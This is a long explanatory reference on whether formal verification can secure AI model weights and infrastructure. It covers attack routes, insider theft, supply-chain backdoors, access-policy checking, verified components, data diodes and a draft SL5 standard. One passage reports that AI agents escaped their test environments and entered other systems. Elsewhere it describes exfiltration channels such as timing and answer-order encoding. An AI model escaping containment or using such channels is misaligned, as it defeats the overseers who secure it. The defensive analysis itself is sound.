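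A cloud customer doesn't control who has physical access to the servers. The operator's staff can reach them, and so can any government able to compel or infiltrate the operator. Confidential computing was the customer's technical protection against these people, but the interposer attacks show that it does not stop them. The customer can at least make sure that its keys go only to machines in a known building. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking the location or accepting only processors on a specific list, and Intel says platform owners can use certificates to show which machines they control. This stops an attacker from using a processor at home to impersonate a cloud server, but the customer still has to trust the people in the building.

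A lab that owns its data centre can choose who has physical access to its servers. It knows which processors it bought, so it can refuse attestations from all others, and it can keep its key server off any outside network. The physical threat then comes mainly from the lab's own technicians, contractors and visitors. An interposer takes only minutes to fit, so the lab would have to supervise anyone who opens a server and inspect the machine afterwards. The lab must also keep out foreign intelligence services itself, which a large cloud company may be better prepared to do.

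Neither the lab nor the cloud company makes its own chips from start to finish. Someone could alter a processor, accelerator or memory module during design, manufacture or delivery, and the guards would let it in. Inspectors can find an extra circuit board on a motherboard, but they cannot practically check billions of transistors inside a chip. Attestation doesn't help because the suspect chip holds the signing key and would report that everything is normal. Buying parts through unpredictable channels, or requiring matching results from two manufacturers' chips before releasing a key, would make an attack harder, but the lab would still have to trust that nobody had compromised both manufacturers' chips.

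## How do attackers get around software that works correctly?

An attacker who cannot break a lab's software or hardware can still log in with a stolen password, bribe an engineer or find a copy of the weights left on an unprotected server. In each case, every program involved may be meeting its specification. RAND lists 38 ways to attack model weights, covering people, buildings and suppliers as well as code, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real organisations.

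### How many of the 38 routes could a proof close?

The table sorts the routes by what formal verification could do about them. The sorting is this reference's judgement, not RAND's. A proof could close a route that depends on a bug in the code it covers. It could narrow a route that depends only partly on such a bug, or one where verified isolation would limit what the attacker gains. It leaves a route untouched if the attacker uses access the software is supposed to grant, or avoids the software altogether.

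| Category | A proof could close | A proof could narrow | A proof leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Bugs with an available patch; individual unknown bugs; a large stock of unknown bugs | Reported bugs without a full patch | |
| Compromising credentials | | Expanding access after a break-in | Tricking staff; guessing passwords; finding exposed passwords or keys |
| Undermining access control | Bugs in the access-control code | Weak encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors | Stealing a secret on which a whole protocol relies |
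| Bypassing the main security system | | Wrong settings; neglected alternative logins | Extra copies of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | | Bugs in machine-learning software; tampering with its supply chain; prompts that make a model run code | Working out weights from a model's answers; training an imitation on the answers |
| Reaching closed data or networks | | Crossing into isolated networks; side channels; eavesdropping | |
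| Physical entry | | Planted USB devices; defeating electronic locks and cameras | Reaching the servers; reaching devices elsewhere; opening secure hardware; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Suppliers | | Equipment and services; third-party code | Vendors who hold the lab's information |
| Recruited or coerced people | | | Bribery or persuasion; extortion; placing a candidate; leverage over the organisation; access that its leaders approve |
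| **Total** | **4** | **16** | **18** |

Some of these judgements are close. Reported bugs without a full patch are in the middle column because RAND's examples include Spectre and Meltdown, which are hardware flaws. Deliberate backdoors are there because a proof can show that a program follows a published algorithm and does nothing else, but the backdoor may be in the algorithm. People have alleged this about Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers. Verified code would reproduce such a backdoor. Eavesdropping is there because verified encryption protects data on a tapped cable but not a spoken conversation.

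The 38 routes differ greatly in importance, so four of them can matter more than their number suggests. One of the four relies on a large stock of zero-days, bugs the software's maker does not yet know about. A zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, and a leading state may have dozens. RAND explains that monitoring software and extra layers of defence can work against an attacker with two zero-days but fail against one with 50, who can defeat each layer in turn. A proof rules out the bugs in the code it covers, however many the attacker has found in other software.

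Attackers also combine routes. In the breach of the password manager LastPass, they exploited a bug in software on an employee's home computer to record the employee's password as it was typed, then used it to reach the company's sensitive data. A proof about LastPass's own servers would not have helped, because the bug was on the home computer and the password was genuine.

Stolen passwords are also cheap, and RAND cites a criminal service that gets past common forms of multifactor login for $400 a month. An attacker may also be able to learn about a model's weights just by being a customer. Researchers have used ordinary access to several OpenAI models to extract the weights of their final layer, which turns a model's internal numbers into a score for each possible next token.

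### An engineer with permission to read

Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from the company's network to his personal cloud account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the chips, network cards and software of Google's AI supercomputers. During this time he was discussing a senior job at one Chinese technology company and founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

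A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit China's government. The theft convictions stood, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

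The judge described the theft by Ding, a Google engineer, as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. His uploads still continued for almost a year, which should worry AI labs. A verified operating system on Google's file servers would not have stopped him if he was allowed to open the files.

RAND mentions that the weights of leading models also leaked from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. In both cases, the company had given copies to outside researchers or customers, and somebody passed one on.

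### A trusted supplier

In March 2024 an engineer noticed that remote logins to a Linux machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, and found a backdoor. A contributor had spent about two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer before adding it. Whoever held a particular secret key could have run commands on any affected server.

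The library still compressed and decompressed files correctly, so a theorem about compression would have held. A proof about the public source code might also not have revealed the backdoor, because some of the malicious instructions were only in the release package and took effect when the library was built. Checking the machine code, as seL4's developers do, should have exposed the change, but a lab would need a proof about the machine code of every library its login software loads.

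### Settings, packages and vendors

Many exposures start without an attacker. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally revealed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. RAND attributes this to an access token that covered more data than its creator intended; the storage system granted the access the token specified.

AI developers have continued to make such mistakes. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database containing users' chats and secret keys open on the internet without a password. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, its web analytics provider, and taken the names and email addresses of some OpenAI customers. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published source code for Claude Code, its programming agent, by leaving a debugging file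 in a release package. These incidents did not expose weights, but a similar mistake with a storage folder could.

AI developers also disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped their test environments and entered other systems. By August, the White House was working with the companies on safety measures, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

For each of these incidents, it matters whether the agent exploited a flaw in the code or used a connection that the environment permitted. A verified hypervisor could have stopped an agent that broke out through a bug in the isolation software. But if engineers had given the agent internet access to install packages, the same hypervisor would have let the agent's traffic through, as configured.

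Even networks that are supposed to be isolated get connected by accident. Many classified government networks automatically test whether they can reach the internet, and one expert told RAND that unintended communication occurs on such networks about 300 times a year.

### Turning an access policy into a formula

A lab can also verify its settings. AWS does this many millions of times a day with a tool called Zelkova, which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe. An AWS access policy is a list of statements. Each one allows or denies certain people certain actions on certain files, sometimes under conditions such as a network address. AWS refuses a request unless some statement allows it and no statement denies it. Zelkova writes this rule as a logical formula:

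access = (some "allow" statement matches) and not (some "deny" statement matches).

It then gives the formula to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. This covers every possible request.

Backes and colleagues give the example of a university course with two policies for its files. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. If p is the person asking and r is the file, the policies become:

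X = (p = student and r = exam) or (p = assistant and (r = exam or r = answers))

Y = (r is in the course folder) and not (p = student and r = answers)

Suppose an engineer wants to replace X with Y and checks whether Y allows everything X allows. The solver looks for a request that X allows and Y denies. X allows only three requests: a student reading the exam, an assistant reading the exam and an assistant reading the answers. All three are for files in the folder, and none is a student reading the answers, so Y allows them all. The solver finds no such request, and the check passes.

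The engineer then asks whether Y allows anything that X did not. The solver looks for a request that makes Y true and X false, and it immediately finds p = stranger, r = answers. Policy Y has made the answers public because its author considered only students.

Both results are correct, but the first check proves only that people who need access to the file have it. To protect its weights, a lab needs the second check, which proves that nobody else has access.

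Real policies are harder to analyse because they contain wildcards, such as "every file whose name starts with this", but Zelkova still answers 99% of questions in less than 160 milliseconds. A lab has little reason to skip such a quick check on the policies that protect its weights. *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a 2022 conference talk, argued that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for access policies, which may be true for many companies.

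### Was it the right policy?

Suppose the engineer fixes Y and Zelkova proves that it allows exactly what X allows. X lets students read the exam, which is harmless the day after the exam but a serious leak the day before. AWS policies can include dates, so the engineer could add one once somebody notices the problem. The solver can compare one policy with another, but it can't compare a policy with what its author meant.

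AWS's ready-made checks for common mistakes also contain human choices. One check detects policies that make data public. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that Zelkova classifies a policy as public if, among other things, it allows access from more than a set number of internet addresses. A thief needs only one allowed address, so a policy could stay below the limit and still let the thief in.

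Checking policies one at a time can also give the wrong answer. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a storage folder whose owner gives access to another organisation's account. That account's administrator then passes the access on to a role called Ace. Ace can now read the folder, although the folder's own policy never mentions Ace and, checked alone, would appear to refuse the request. A lab that gives a vendor's account access to a folder therefore also lets the vendor's administrator decide who can read it.

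AWS has built a second tool that models how all the policies combine. AWS uses tests, not a proof, to check that the model agrees with the software that makes the real decisions, which handles about a billion requests a second. Barnett and colleagues report that these tests uncovered unusual cases that led AWS to correct its documentation. Customers can therefore hardly be expected to predict every combination themselves.

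A perfect policy check would still have approved Ding's access if Google's policy allowed engineers in his position to read those documents, because the formula contains an account name but not the intentions of the person using the account.

### Requiring two people

Two-person approval reduces what one dishonest employee or one stolen password can do. The lab's key store would release the key to the weights, or accept a change to the access policy, only after two authorised people had signed the same request. This would block the attack described earlier, in which someone takes over one administrator account and edits a policy. The rule is also short enough to verify, by proving that no key leaves the store unless two different authorised people have signed for it.

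This rule would move bribery, extortion and placing a candidate from the table's "untouched" column to its "narrow" column. Suppose 50 people can each release the key alone, and a foreign intelligence service has a 1% chance of recruiting any given person. The chance that it recruits at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. If release takes two people, the service needs at least two recruits, and the chance falls to about 9%. Cutting the list to ten people who can each act alone lowers it almost as much, to about 10%. Requiring two people from a list of ten lowers it to about 0.4%.

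These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if each recruitment were independent. A service that has recruited one employee can use that person to find another or to persuade an honest colleague to sign. RAND points out that recruiters rarely have to reveal whom they work for. They can tell an employee who wants more openness that the files will go to a transparency campaign, and tell one who worries about AI that the plan will slow its development.

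Attackers can also exploit emergency procedures. Experts told RAND that even well-protected systems may give a few people in operations or legal departments "break glass" access, sometimes to every encryption key. An attacker could also disable an important service and wait for staff to skip the usual approvals as they rush to restore it. The theorem about two signatures helps only if the key store has no emergency exception, and a lab would have to accept some downtime to do without one.

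### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Two-person approval suits a key that people rarely need, but it would not have suited the documents Ding took, because engineers could not work if they needed a second person's approval for every design document.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the most valuable knowledge of this kind "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They list 44 ways to steal these insights. Six apply only to insights, including approaching former employees, reading over someone's shoulder and drawing out secrets in conversation. The experts they consulted were most concerned about attacks that work through people.

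Weights are easier to guard than algorithmic insights because they are enormous and can stay on a few servers. Even a valuable insight may be only a few lines of pseudocode. The attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design used in most language models, is simple enough to leak in a casual conversation. An insight also exists in code, documents, slides and the memories of everyone who works with it, and outsiders can sometimes work it out from how a product behaves.

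Stolen weights let a thief run one model immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every later model if the thief has chips, data and skilled engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

The labs' main defence is compartmentalisation, giving each person access to only the part of the work they need. Verified software could help enforce this by controlling who can open which files. It could also restrict internal AI coding assistants, which can read the whole codebase and may otherwise reveal one team's secrets to another. But it can't stop people from repeating what they have read in files they were allowed to open.

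Stronger protection therefore means restricting people. For the highest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe shielded facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These measures would change how a lab works. They suggest that a lab might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2.

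## Which parts of an AI computing stack can be verified today?

Today, a lab could run verified software only in small, slow-changing parts of an AI cluster, including cryptographic routines, key stores, thin isolation layers and some firmware. Linux, the GPU software, the cluster scheduler and production model servers remain mostly unverified, and unencrypted weights pass through several of them.

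Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes a June 2026 RAND report on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure AI infrastructure. RAND's AI security centre also conceived and funded HighVoltage, a project in which the companies Galois and Math, Inc. aim to show that AI-assisted verification works on real infrastructure software. According to Galois' *High Voltage*, millions of lines of old C code remain largely unverified because human experts are scarce and the tools are fragmented.

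The table goes up the stack from the firmware. Products differ widely, so the sizes are only orders of magnitude.

| Layer | Lines of code | Pace of change | Proofs so far | What a lab still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware, management controllers | Hundreds of thousands to millions | A few updates a year | Memory safety of AWS's earliest boot code | Most server firmware; the controller's own operating system |
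| GPU firmware and drivers | Over a million | New versions every month or two | Parts of NVIDIA's firmware | The driver, the calculation libraries and the rest of the firmware |
| Hypervisor | About 10,000 for seL4, far more for mainstream products | Slow for a small core | seL4, the Nitro Isolation Engine, a prototype for Arm's confidential computing | Code that attaches devices; boot code |
| Linux | Over 40 million | New version every nine or ten weeks | Isolated pieces, such as some cryptography | Nearly everything |
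| Network cards and encryptors | Thousands for a small encryptor, far more for a card | A few updates a year | Some of the cryptography | Card firmware, network software |
| Cryptographic libraries | Up to a few thousand per algorithm | Slow, because standards are fixed | Several algorithms in production libraries | Compilers, processor-specific instructions, often timing |
| Cluster scheduler | Hundreds of thousands to millions | Several releases a year | A few add-on controllers | The scheduler itself |
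| Model server | Hundreds for a teaching program, hundreds of thousands in production | Every few weeks | Two small servers | GPU calculations, batching, most features |
| Key store | Thousands | Rare | Research devices, down to the circuit | Physical security, the people who approve requests |

### Firmware and management controllers

Firmware runs before the operating system and determines what loads next, so an attacker who alters it can replace a verified kernel with a different one. AWS has proved that the earliest boot code in its data centres is memory-safe, using a model checker, a tool that automatically explores everything a program can do within set limits. This boot code is short and does one job, whereas the firmware that runs after it on a typical server supports many devices and can exceed a million lines.

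Baseboard management controllers are harder to verify because many run their own copy of Linux, with a web server for administrators. Many can also replace the main machine's firmware. In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a bug that let them skip the login in MegaRAC, a widely used controller product. Until someone offers a controller small enough to verify, a lab's best protection is to keep these devices on a separate network that few people can reach.

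NVIDIA writes some of its security-critical firmware in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proof. SPARK's tools can prove that a program never overflows a number or reads outside an array, and engineers can also prove that chosen functions meet a contract. These proofs suit code that checks the signature on the next piece of firmware, where one missed length check could let an attacker in. The firmware is closed-source, so customers cannot rerun the proofs or see exactly what they cover.

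### Why GPU software is hard to verify

In 2022 NVIDIA published the source code for the part of its driver that runs inside the Linux kernel, roughly a million lines. But much of the work happens in closed firmware on the GPU and in the closed CUDA libraries that programs use to run calculations. Outsiders cannot write proofs about that source code because they cannot read it. They could study the compiled files instead, but NVIDIA does not fully document the GPU's native instructions, so they would first have to work out what each instruction does.

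Direct memory access causes a different difficulty. An IOMMU can confine a GPU to its own virtual machine's memory, but only if the hypervisor keeps the following statement true:

if device d belongs to virtual machine v, then every page of memory that the IOMMU lets d reach also belongs to v.

This is an invariant, like the one for the copying loop, and the difficult step is taking a page away from v. Before giving the page to another virtual machine, the hypervisor has to delete the page's entry in the IOMMU's table, clear any cached copies of that entry, wait for writes already on their way to finish, and then wipe the page. If it gives the page away before clearing the cached copies, the GPU can still write to the page even though the table looks correct. A proof would need a model of the IOMMU that includes its caches and the delays, and would hold only if the real hardware follows the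 model.

GPUs in a large server or a whole rack can read one another's memory over NVIDIA's NVLink, bypassing the host processor and its IOMMU's checks. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can each exchange up to 1.8 terabytes a second this way, half in each direction, so a model with a trillion one-byte weights could cross from one GPU to another in little more than a second. No small verified processor could inspect traffic at that rate. Engineers could instead verify the program that sets which GPUs may communicate, but they would still depend on the GPUs and switches to enforce those settings.

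### Does any accelerator run under a verified hypervisor?

AWS has described the Nitro Isolation Engine on servers with its own Graviton5 processors. It is unclear whether the engine also runs on any of AWS's accelerator servers, but the answer would matter little for now because the engine's proof does not yet cover PCI devices. seL4's proofs similarly leave out the IOMMU. A lab could use either system as the hypervisor for its accelerators, but the proofs would not cover the accelerators' access to memory.

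A lab that has whole servers to itself also needs a hypervisor for a different reason than a cloud company does, because it has no other tenants to keep out. It would mainly want the hypervisor to confine its own copy of Linux if an attacker takes it over, and that copy of Linux controls the GPU.

Arm's confidential computing architecture uses a similar split to AWS's. An ordinary hypervisor manages the machine, while a small piece of firmware, the Realm Management Monitor, checks every change to the memory of protected virtual machines. In 2022 researchers from Columbia University and Arm verified a prototype of this firmware in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, including its behavior when several cores run it at once. Arm has also proved security properties of the specification and run automated checks on an implementation. A buyer would have to find out how much of this verification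 applies to the firmware on a particular chip.

Researchers have also built a formal model of Intel's TDX and checked that it preserves confidentiality and integrity. That result covers the architecture, so it does not rule out physical attacks such as TEE.fail, in which attackers read a server's memory traffic.

### Linux and the network

Linux has more than 40 million lines of code, most of them in drivers. A single server uses only a fraction of these, but even two million lines would be about 200 times as many as seL4 has. If the specification grew in proportion and effort rose with the square of size, as it did for seL4, the proof would take 40,000 times the work, or 440,000 person-years compared with seL4's 11. Linux is more modular than seL4, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still be far too much work for people to prove by hand. Engineers can verify useful pieces, and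 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes AI-written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

RAND's design for secure inference facilities avoids much of this problem by calling for components with only the few features they need. This gives a lab less flexibility, but verifying such components is more realistic than verifying a general-purpose operating system.

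Network encryption is a better candidate for proof because an encryptor does one job. WireGuard, a program in the Linux kernel that encrypts traffic between machines, has about 4,000 lines of code and can use verified code for part of its key exchange. Galois is using AI to verify older virtual private network software, which also encrypts traffic between machines.

A verified encryptor protects data on a cable only from the point of encryption onward. To save time during training, network cards often read unencrypted gradients directly from GPU memory. If the encryptor is a separate box outside the server, the card and its closed firmware have access to all of this data. If the server encrypted the data before it reached the card, the card would no longer be part of the trusted computing base for secrecy, but the server would have to encrypt hundreds of gigabits a second for each card without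 slowing training.

### Cryptographic code

Cryptography is the part of the stack where verified code is already widely used. It suits verification because the code is short and each algorithm has a standard that defines exactly what it should compute and rarely changes. AWS's cryptographic library and HACL* both have proofs, and Microsoft is now adding them to SymCrypt, the library used in Windows and Azure.

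Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports complete proofs for SHA-3, which computes fingerprints of data, and for ML-KEM. Test versions of Windows already run this code. One step of ML-KEM, the number-theoretic transform, shows how the method works. It rearranges 256 numbers so that the computer can multiply polynomials quickly. Over and over, it takes two of the numbers, a and b, and a constant z, which is a power of 17, and replaces them as follows:

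a becomes a + zb, and b becomes a − zb,

keeping only the remainder after division by 3,329.

The specification, written in Lean, copies the three nested loops in the official standard, so a reviewer can compare the two line by line. Engineers can also run it on official examples to test it. The Rust code looks different because it uses special instructions to process many numbers at once. The tool Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, turning functions that change an array in place into ones that take an array and return a new one. This translation is possible because Rust restricts which code may change a piece of memory.

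The theorem is that if all 256 inputs are valid, the Rust function returns valid numbers that match the specification. Suppose a is 3,000 and zb leaves a remainder of 2,000. The sum is 5,000, so the code has to subtract 3,329 to get 1,671. If the programmer forgot the subtraction, the result would still be mathematically equivalent to 1,671, but it would not be a valid number and the proof would fail. The mistake matters because ML-KEM later packs each number into 12 bits, which hold at most 4,095, so 5,000 would become 904.

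Microsoft leaves the product code as its engineers wrote it and generates a separate model for each type of processor. The proof relies on Aeneas, the Rust compiler, and small, hand-reviewed models of some processor instructions. The theorems cover only the code's results, so they do not rule out timing leaks. For developers who cannot read Lean, automatically generated web pages list each theorem's conditions and remaining assumptions, which is much of what a buyer would want to see.

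AES-GCM, the next item on Microsoft's list, may be more useful to a lab than ML-KEM because it can encrypt the weights themselves, while ML-KEM only sets up keys. AWS already has proofs for AES-GCM, though only for selected input lengths.

### The cluster scheduler

The scheduler decides which job runs on which machine. Kubernetes, a widely used one, has millions of lines of code and about three major releases a year. It relies on controllers, programs that repeatedly compare what is running with what should be running and correct any difference. In 2024 Anvil, a research project led from the University of Illinois, verified three such controllers. Its main theorem is that if the desired state stops changing, the cluster eventually reaches that state and stays there, even after crashes.

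This is good evidence that researchers can verify practical cluster software, but the theorem is about reliability. The desired state could include a hostile job on a machine that holds the weights, and a verified controller would start it. A lab would get more protection from a small check outside the scheduler, such as a key server that releases the weights' decryption key only to approved machines. The scheduler could still waste computing time or stop jobs, but it could not decrypt the weights by itself.

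### Verified inference servers

*Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) presents two small model servers with proofs. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's promise not to keep customers' requests. Providers have broken this promise. In November 2026, the marketplace OpenRouter removed 125 services from its zero-retention list after an investigation found privacy failures. Enclaves alone do not prevent retention, because approved software can return the right answer and also log the customer's request.

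Verity, the first of the two servers, runs Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 600 million weights. Its proofs cover both the calculation and the delivery of the answer. One property is a form of noninterference. While a model writes an answer, it keeps intermediate results for each token in a store called the KV cache. Let w be the weights, r the current request, and m and m′ any two possible leftovers from earlier requests. The server must satisfy:

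response(w, r, m) = response(w, r, m′).

Suppose Alice's request filled 900 places in the cache and Bob's fills 50. If the server mistakenly reads 60 places for Bob, ten of them still contain Alice's data. Every read is inside the buffer, so a proof of memory safety would not rule out this error. But Bob's answer could change with Alice's data, so the equation would fail.

The teaching program llama2.c runs Llama 2 models on an ordinary processor in about 700 lines of code. Bastion leaves it unmodified and proves that the compiled program cannot create, change or delete files and can write output only to one private channel. The proof holds for any weights with the layout of the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model, so weights chosen by a saboteur could not make the program write a file, although they could still make it give harmful answers.

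Both designs protect customers from the company that runs the model, so their theorems only partly help a lab protect its weights from intruders. Bastion limits where data can go but not what the program sends there, so its theorem would still hold if the program wrote the weights to its private channel. Verity's correctness proof is more useful, because a server that returns exactly what the model computes cannot add bytes of the weights to its answers.

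Extending Verity's approach to a large model would be difficult. A frontier model with a trillion weights is more than 1,600 times the size of Qwen3-0.6B, and it runs across many GPUs. Computers also round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions matters. In a common 16-bit format, adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, because each sum is rounded down, but adding the two ones first gives 2,050. Production servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of additions. Bob's answer can then depend slightly on who else is using the server, which violates the equation.

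Engineers could fix the order and accept a slower server. They could also write a specification that allows small differences, but code could then leak data through those differences, just as it could under the specification that let it put any value in a public register.

### Key stores

A key store is much easier to verify than a model server because it has few features and doesn't need to be fast. It checks whether a request is allowed, then uses or releases a key. In 2024, researchers at MIT used a framework called Parfait to verify the software and hardware of two small security devices, one of which signs messages. The proof runs from a short description of the application down to the processor's circuit. It covers timing as well as output, so someone who watches every digital signal on the device's connections learns nothing beyond what the description permits. It does not cover an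 attacker who opens the device or measures its power use.

These were research devices, and a lab would still have to add features such as backups and two-person approval. But a verified key store is a realistic near-term project. It would protect the keys even if an attacker took over the surrounding servers, though not any weights those servers had already decrypted.

### Connecting a proof to a running machine

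The code that checks attestations is another small component worth verifying, because mistakes in it are common. Kang and his colleagues audited six enclave-based inference systems and found nine recurring types of failure. In some cases the check passed even though the server was running a different model, and in others it passed without evidence that the processor and the GPU had taken part in the same calculation. A key server could prevent both errors with a short rule that releases the key only if the signatures are valid, the software and model are on an approved list, and the processor's and GPU's reports belong to the same session.

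Researchers have verified that an attestation manager for Linux carries out the steps of an attestation correctly. The manager still depends on Linux's access controls to stop an attacker from replacing it. Attestation also describes the software at launch, so it would not reveal an attacker who exploits a memory error later.

Few customers of the large providers can use any of this yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that the interfaces for Google's and AWS's hosted models did not offer enclave-protected inference, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document it. NVIDIA's H100 and B200 GPUs already have the necessary hardware features, and *Beyond Training* estimates that providers could offer such inference within two or three years if a regulator required it. A lab that runs its own servers does not have to wait for those interfaces.

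A customer who receives only a fingerprint of closed software, such as NVIDIA's firmware, cannot tell which proofs apply to it. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes using certificates from two enclaves. One enclave compiles the source code and certifies which program it produced. The other runs automated checks on the same source code, potentially including formal proofs, and certifies the results. If both certificates identify the same source, and the machine attests that it is running the compiled program, the customer can conclude that the program comes from code that passed the checks, without seeing the code.

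In principle, a GPU manufacturer could use this to give customers evidence about its firmware without publishing it. Imamura's working prototype only runs Bandit, a tool that searches Python programs for risky patterns but doesn't prove anything about the code. The prototype also uses Intel's SGX. WireTap and TEE.fail extracted SGX attestation keys, and an attacker with such a key could forge both certificates.

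## Can small verified gateways keep the weights from leaving?

Unencrypted weights pass through a lot of software that nobody can verify today. A lab can leave that software unchanged, assume an attacker controls all of it, and enclose it with only a few openings. Engineers then verify only the gateways at those openings. The HACMS quadcopter used a small version of this design, in which the Linux partition could pass on only bounding boxes.

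A proof about such a gateway has to cover every program that might run inside the enclosure, including one the attacker wrote:

for every program X inside, each message that X gets through the gateway is a permitted one.

Because X can be anything, the lab can change the enclosed software every day without redoing the proof. But it must find every opening into or out of the enclosure. An inference cluster takes in requests, updates, keys and administrators' commands, and it sends out answers, logs and error reports. If the engineers overlook a maintenance port, an attacker can use it to bypass the verified gateway.

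Governments already use guarded gateways, called cross-domain solutions, to move data between networks with different levels of secrecy, but current ones generally lack formal proofs. In an AI data centre, the gateway has to sit at the edge of the cluster because, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, training clusters carry so much internal traffic that dividing the network and inspecting data become less useful.

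### RAND's sealed data centre

RAND's August 2026 design applies this strategy to a facility that only runs finished models. It divides the facility into strict partitions, connects them through data diodes, and uses formally verified protocols for the traffic between them. RAND wants engineers to plan security from the overall concept down to the circuits.

A typical data diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light detector at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so no software there can send anything back. An attacker can change a firewall's rules after taking it over, but would have to physically rebuild a diode to send data the other way.

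An inference service needs traffic both ways, so the simplest layout would have two diodes, one for incoming requests and one for outgoing answers. The outgoing diode would carry weights as easily as answers, but it would force everything leaving the facility through one place, where a gateway can check it.

Diodes also remove a hidden way to leak data. On an ordinary network, the receiver acknowledges each packet, and the sender resends any that are lost. An intruder on the receiving machine could encode data by slightly delaying some acknowledgements, with a delay standing for 1 and no delay for 0. A diode allows no acknowledgements, so the sender must add redundant data and accept that an occasional message will not arrive.

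The verified protocol determines what may pass through the outward diode. A useful specification might require that:

- every outgoing message answers one logged request, and no request gets more than one answer;
- the message contains only valid token numbers, up to an agreed length, with no spare fields;
- answers leave in the order in which the requests arrived, at fixed times.

The last clause matters because ten finished answers can leave in 3,628,800 different orders, so an intruder who chose the order could send almost 22 bits without changing a word. A program that enforces these clauses could be short enough to verify. But the clauses control only the form of the messages, and the unverified software inside still determines the tokens.

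RAND accepts that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Comer and Young (2026) make similar choices in *Applying STPA*, a presentation on protecting an AI data centre from states. These include very few staff on site and a service that tolerates delays, which lets the gateway inspect each answer and hold it until its scheduled time. Fixed software keeps the proofs valid because nobody changes the verified programs, but it presumably makes every repair or new model a major operation.

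### The draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers training as well as inference. It is a draft overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US government agencies use. An overlay keeps the catalogue's text and adds guidance, so an organisation that already follows the catalogue can see what is new.

The draft has 43 controls in ten families. Eleven concern systems and communications, nine concern suppliers, and the rest cover areas such as access, staff, buildings, purchasing and software integrity. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features. Later versions will build on the US Defense Department's existing rules for classified cloud systems.

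Under the draft, a lab's SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. It contains Weight Enclaves, which are isolated areas for work that needs direct access to the weights: training, fine-tuning, inference and research into a model's internal workings. Each of these enclaves is a whole group of machines, unlike the processor enclaves described earlier. Only tested and signed code may run there, and nobody may program interactively. Staff do other research in the wider SL5 network, where they can send requests to a model but cannot read its weights.

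Hardware limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. Thiergart and colleagues treat this limit as the defence that still works if an attack goes undetected. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and enclaves may not connect to one another over a network. To move a whole model to another site, a lab has to carry it there on encrypted drives.

The wider network may span several sites. At each end of a link between sites, the draft requires two encryptors in series, from different suppliers. If a flaw makes the inner device send data unencrypted, the outer device still encrypts it before it reaches the cable. If an attacker controls the outer device, the attacker gets only data that the inner device has already encrypted.

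The benefit depends on the two devices having different flaws. If a state has a 10% chance of being able to defeat each device, and the chances are independent, it has a 1% chance of being able to defeat both. If both suppliers use the same faulty cryptographic library, the chance of defeating both could stay close to 10%. A lab could use a verified encryptor as one of the devices, and an attacker would then need an ordinary bug in one and a false assumption behind the proof in the other. Thiergart and colleagues still list as an open question whether even paired encryptors can protect a long-distance link from a state.

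### What the draft asks of formal methods

No control in the draft requires a machine-checked proof. The closest is an example in a control about the code that runs on accelerators. An intruder who controls the host computer might cause harm by combining approved operations that are safe in normal use. For instance, if one operation copies a block of memory into a work area and another sends out its contents as a result, the intruder could run them in sequence to send out weights.

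Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to prevent this. The accelerator's firmware could accept operations only in an approved order. Or the lab could combine many operations into one GPU program, called a fused kernel, and use only fused kernels that someone has "verified to not exfiltrate data". The draft does not define "verified", so careful testing might qualify.

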